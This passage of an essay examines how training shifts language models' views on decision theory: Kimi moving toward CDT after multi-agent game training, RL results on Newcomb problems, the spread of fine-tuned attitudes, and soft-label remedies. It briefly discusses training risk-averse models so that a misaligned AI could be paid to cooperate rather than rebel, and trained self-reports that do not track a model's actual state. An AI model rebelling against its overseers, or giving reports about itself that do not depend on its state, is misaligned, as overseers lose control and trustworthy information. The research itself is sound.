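- Each defector faces 10 cooperators and 5 defectors, and scores (10 × 2 + 5 × 0)/15 = 1.33.
- The group's average is (10 × 0.2 + 6 × 1.33)/16 = 0.625.

Defectors score above the average and cooperators score below it, so training reinforces defection. With these payoffs, a defector scores 1.13 more than a cooperator in the same group no matter how the group is divided, so the pressure continues until all 16 attempts defect and score 0. Each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated.

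This grading rule compares the two actions while holding the other attempts fixed, just as CDT compares taking one box with taking both while holding the contents of the opaque box fixed. The rule itself favored acting as CDT recommends, even though the experimenters didn't reward Kimi for saying that CDT is correct.

After 70 rounds of training, the experimenters asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before training. On the 130 attitude questions from DTBench, a decision-theory benchmark, 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, while 2 moved the other way. If each of these 26 moves had been equally likely to go either way, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 100,000 tries. One more answer moved from agreeing with neither theory to agreeing only with CDT.

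Only 3 of the 24 questions were about a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Another 7 involved a predictor and 8 several parties, so the change clearly spread beyond the trained games. The benchmark gives less evidence that it reached abstract questions, where 3 answers moved toward CDT and 2 toward EDT. Answers to the open-ended question about the correct theory are better evidence that it did.

Kimi still answered just under 90% of DTBench's capability questions correctly. A benchmark that tested only whether Kimi could identify what each theory recommends would have given little sign that Kimi's own view had changed.

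### Kimi and the LessWrong survey

One attitude question mentions a 2013 survey in which users of the forum LessWrong favored one-boxing over two-boxing by about nine to one. It asks whether, given this result, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Before training, Kimi treated the survey as some evidence for EDT, much as a conciliationist might. In an early trial run, the trained model chose CDT and dismissed the forum's users as "wannabe rationalists".

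The final model behaved less dramatically than that. Its first answer to this question was still EDT. The share of CDT answers rose from 11.8% before training to 25.4% after, over about 1,000 attempts each. Kimi had also insulted LessWrong before training. Just over half of the untrained model's CDT answers made a negative claim about LessWrong that included a hostile term from a list of 25, compared with just over a third after training. Training also made Kimi less likely to say that LessWrong users are systematically overconfident, from 80 times in 100 to 58. The experimenters concluded that the hostility comes with the CDT verdict and that Kimi probably hadn't become more hostile to LessWrong in general.

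Whether Kimi expressed its new view also depended on the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it answered yes 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 times after. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it answered yes 0 times out of 20 before and after training, even though most people there recommend cooperating. Evaluators can use consistency checks like this to see whether a trained opinion carries over to related questions.

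### What the experiment leaves open

The experimenters designed the games to make the effect easy to find. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. Other multi-agent training might create similar pressure, probably weaker and noisier but for much longer. They don't know how large the effect would be, and further training might easily reverse it. So far, stronger models have favored CDT less, which suggests that ordinary training hasn't had this effect on a large scale.

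It is also less obvious than it looks that EDT recommends cooperating in these games, because the copies choose separately and Kimi doesn't always make the same choice. Imagine a model that has no idea how likely it is to cooperate and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. If it cooperates, its estimate of that probability rises to 2/3, and if it defects, the estimate falls to 1/3. The expected payoffs under EDT are then:

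- Cooperate: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3
- Defect: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

So this model should defect under EDT as well. It should cooperate only if it thinks its copies are more strongly correlated, for example because they always act alike. Some commenters on the post think functional decision theory also recommends defecting here. Kimi may have moved toward CDT partly because people associate CDT with defecting, and not because the training ruled out the alternatives.

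Grading each attempt on the combined payoff of both players would have favored cooperation instead. In the group above, a cooperator would score (9 × 2 + 6 × 1)/15 = 1.6 and a defector (10 × 1 + 5 × 0)/15 = 0.67. In the discussion below the post, the experimenters say that developers probably already reward teams in roughly this way when they train groups of agents. It is an open question whether this would make a model more sympathetic to EDT, but a developer who chooses a grading rule for purely practical reasons could clearly influence the model's decision theory.

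### Why learning by trial and error can lead to two-boxing

The pressure to defect wouldn't have surprised theorists. Five years earlier, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues had studied what happens when a program learns by trial and error in situations like Newcomb's problem, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In their version, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the program will one-box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. The opaque box holds 10 units with probability *p* and is otherwise empty. The other box always holds 5.

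| Chance of one-boxing | Average payoff when it one-boxes | Average payoff when it two-boxes | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing in every row, so a program that tries both will gradually two-box more often. As it does, it moves down the table and gets less overall.

Bell and colleagues proved that if a program estimates the value of each action and increasingly chooses the best one, it can only settle on a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it calls for is at least as good as the alternatives, given that the program follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, even though one-boxing every time would earn twice as much.

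The result holds only under two conditions. The program must keep trying both actions, since a program that always one-boxes won't discover that two-boxing pays more. The predictor must also respond to the program's general policy. If it instead predicts each actual choice with 99% accuracy, one-boxing earns far more money on average, and ordinary learning will favor it. Which side of the dispute trial and error favors therefore depends on what the predictor responds to.

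The proof doesn't cover Kimi's training, which adjusted the probability of each action directly without first estimating the action's value, though both methods rely on the same comparison. The theory is also only about what a program does, so the experimenters couldn't have used it to predict that Kimi would start to endorse CDT when asked about philosophy.

### How far a trained attitude spreads

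Other experiments confirm that narrow training can change a model's answers elsewhere, sometimes unexpectedly. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tested six models on kinds of items left out of training. The beliefs behind the reactions still gained 14 to 23 percentage points, and removing the test items most similar to the training material made little difference.

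In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one version of a model to support teams from coastal US states and another to support teams from the South. They expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions changed their answers to some of the nine political questions they were asked, but in similar ways and with no clear political lean. A developer therefore can't rely on common sense to guess which other answers will change after training a model to answer "one box" in Newcomb's problem.

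Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, that looked at whether training an attitude into a model also damages its judgment. They wanted models that would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of enormous resources, in the hope that people could then pay a misaligned AI to cooperate instead of rebelling. They described a character with a precise attitude to risk, and trained four open models to answer as they would if given the description, even when it was absent.

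The target was a utility of −exp(−0.01*x*) for a gain of *x* dollars. With this utility function, a coin toss for $100 is worth about $38, so the agent should prefer a certain $40. An agent that maximizes expected money values the toss at $50 and should take it. An answer key can record which choice fits the formula, but someone who takes the coin toss isn't irrational just for having a different attitude to risk.

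Dhoot and colleagues trained each model on 12 versions of the risk-averse character. For comparison, they also trained it on a risk-seeking character, a risk-neutral one and an unrelated one who looks after a small town's mineral collection.

The study measured the models' judgment with LMCA, the benchmark of rated arguments. Before training, the average error was 0.355 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.318 for Gemma-4-31B. After training on risk aversion, it was 0.341 to 0.357 for the 12B model and 0.310 to 0.324 for the 31B model, all within the margin of error of the original scores. The mineral-collector models did worse, with errors of 0.378 and 0.347. This shows that the test could detect damage, which makes the risk-aversion result more convincing. The study has no comparable LMCA scores for its two Qwen models.

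The models' views on decision theory were less stable. The table shows the share of DTBench attitude questions on which each model's answer agreed with EDT or CDT. (Some answers agree with both or neither.)

| Model | EDT: before, risk-averse, mineral collector | CDT: before, risk-averse, mineral collector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63%, 53%, 59% | 46%, 53%, 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63%, 59%, 58% | 44%, 48%, 47% |
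| Qwen3.8-27B | 74%, 65%, 66% | 43%, 47%, 48% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70%, 69%, 73% | 44%, 44%, 40% |

On average, risk-averse training reduced agreement with EDT in all four models and raised agreement with CDT in three. Dhoot and colleagues think this suits a risk-averse agent. An agent who treats her choice as evidence about what many copies will do may see a risky gamble as one of many whose results will average out, and so become less cautious. But training on the mineral collector character shifted two of the models about as much, and training on the risk-seeking character moved Qwen3.5-9B even further from EDT, to 47% agreement. Much of the shift may therefore come from training on any character.

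All four models also became more likely to prefer short-term rewards, a side effect that is easier to link to risk aversion. Gemma-4-31B's share of such answers rose from 7% to about 26%, while the mineral collector's stayed at 6%.

### When a model's answer stops being evidence

Training can also make an answer less informative without making it wrong. Suppose one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem are initially equally likely to be right, and a model judging for itself would pick the right one 60% of the time. If that model one-boxes, the probability that one-boxing is right rises to 60%.

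Now suppose a developer trains the model on the key "one-box", and it then has a 90% chance of repeating the key and a 10% chance of judging for itself. It will one-box 96% of the time if one-boxing is right and 94% of the time if it is wrong. A one-boxing answer therefore raises the probability that one-boxing is right only from 50% to 50.5%. If the model two-boxes, it must have judged for itself, so the probability that two-boxing is right is still 60%. An answer that goes against a model's training can be much better evidence than one that agrees with it.

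The same problem is clearer in research on AI consciousness, because developers train models on what to say about themselves. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced these self-descriptions through the training of two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the text the models first learned from, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that taught OLMo 2 to act as an assistant. Further training on preferred answers made claims to be conscious rarer.

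Šekrst sets two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence that the statement is true. The statement must really be about the model that produces it, and it must depend on the state it reports. If a model has been trained to deny being conscious and would do so whether or not it was, its denial fails the second condition. Many people already discount a model's claim to be conscious for this reason, and Šekrst argues that they should discount its denials too.

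The answers also depended heavily on format. Removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak had more effect than any rewording of the questions, and the trained models largely went back to their earlier behavior. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading systems, which are larger and go through much more training.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem, whichever answer is in the key. If a developer has trained a model to two-box, the model's choice is almost no evidence for two-boxing. But the model can also give an argument, which people can assess for themselves in a way they can't assess its report about its inner life. Answer D correctly identifies the premise that divides the two sides, and this is useful even if the model learned it from a training example.

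Developers could help by recording how a model answers contested questions before and after each stage of training. If the model chose one box in Newcomb's problem just as often before it was rewarded for doing so, the rewards don't explain its answer, although its pretraining text still might.

### What rewarding answers A to D would teach

A reward applies to a whole answer, so a model can learn something from it that the developer didn't intend. Rewarding A encourages one-boxing, but it also encourages the idea that whatever makes people rich is rational. In Wells's blue-eyes variant, that idea would lead the model to leave $1,000 behind for no reason. Rewarding B encourages two-boxing, along with the rule of choosing whatever pays more in every case. If the model learns that rule without limiting it to cases the agent can't influence, it would advise the driver not to pay the extortionist.

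Rewarding C teaches a model that "philosophers disagree" earns full marks. The model could then give that answer to the version with a $1,001 prize, where EDT and CDT agree, or to any other question that sounds philosophical.

D is the best of the four to reward, since most of it explains the dispute. But it ends by recommending one box without giving a reason, and the reward reinforces that recommendation too. The developer could instead write two versions of D, one recommending each choice, and give them equal scores. GX-Chen and colleagues show that training with equal scores leaves the relative odds of two answers unchanged. A model that started out recommending one box nine times as often as two boxes would still do so, but the training wouldn't have added to its bias.

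### Can developers avoid training on a verdict?

The simplest precaution is to keep attitude questions out of training and use them only to monitor the model. This prevents the developer from directly rewarding a side, and it keeps the questions useful as a test. Its main weakness is that rewards on other tasks can still affect the model's answers. In the Kimi experiment, a model changed its decision theory after training on games about things like price cards. Developers therefore also need to compare the answers from before and after training.

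Soft labels are another option. Instead of training a model on the majority's answer, the developer trains it on the full spread of answers. For philosophers' views on Newcomb's problem, the target would be 44% one-boxing and 56% two-boxing instead of 100% two-boxing. If *q* is the probability the model gives to one-boxing, its loss is

−0.44 ln *q* − 0.56 ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = 0.44.

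*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on three datasets, each labeled by many people. On all three, soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the spread of human answers without making them less accurate. The paper reports an average improvement of 32%, but the scores in its main table imply an average of about 20%: about 32% on images, 16% on judgments of politeness and 13% on ChaosNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs.

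Soft labels work best with many opinions per question. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that when few opinions were available, training on individual people's labels did slightly better in all 12 comparisons, though no difference was statistically significant after correction. Singh and colleagues also tested only models that sort items into categories, not ones that write answers.

The main objection to using soft labels for contested questions is that they teach a model to match poll results, and a model can do that without telling any user about the dispute. The labels also depend on whose opinions the developer uses.

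Xiao and colleagues propose a similar remedy for training with a reward model. They replace the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The bonus is designed to make the model's final split among answers match the graders' split, whatever the model's starting point. Their first version encouraged meaningless text, and one small model's output became almost random. They then restricted the bonus to answers that the original model found reasonably likely, which brought two models' preferences 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's than standard training did. The method shares the main drawback of soft labels, because it makes the model reproduce the graders' opinions.

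A developer who wants better reasoning could reward arguments instead of verdicts, using expert ratings like those in LMCA. The model could then earn full marks for defending either choice well. But a slight bias in the grader can become a large one in the model. Suppose the grader scores the one-boxing version of D at 0.75 and an equally good two-boxing version at 0.70. If the model starts evenly split, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would make it one-box 62% of the time, and a weight of 0.01 would make it one-box 99% of the time. The developer would need to check the grader on matched pairs like this one and correct even small differences before training.

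In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) has a broader aim, which is for AI systems to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Philosophers often test a principle against unfamiliar cases, then revise the principle or their judgment of the case until the two fit. Two-boxers did this when they limited the dominance principle to things the agent can't influence, in response to the extortionist's threat. Carlsmith thinks AI systems will need the same skill to apply human concepts sensibly in situations unlike those in their training.

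The essay separates the ability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to gain the ability eventually, so the bigger worry is whether they will use it. Training can change the disposition without removing the ability. For example, Kimi could still describe what each theory recommends after training changed which one it favored.

The main objection is that this aim gives developers nothing definite to reward. Carlsmith acknowledges that human-like philosophy may be especially hard to evaluate and may be specific to humans instead of objectively correct. Philosophers have reflected on Newcomb's problem for more than 50 years and still disagree, so "what humans would endorse on reflection" doesn't settle whether to reward one-boxing or two-boxing. It may still settle which ways of reasoning to reward in some cases. For example, a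 developer could reward a model for noticing without a hint that its reason for two-boxing also implies that the driver shouldn't pay, and for then either revising the reason or defending that conclusion.
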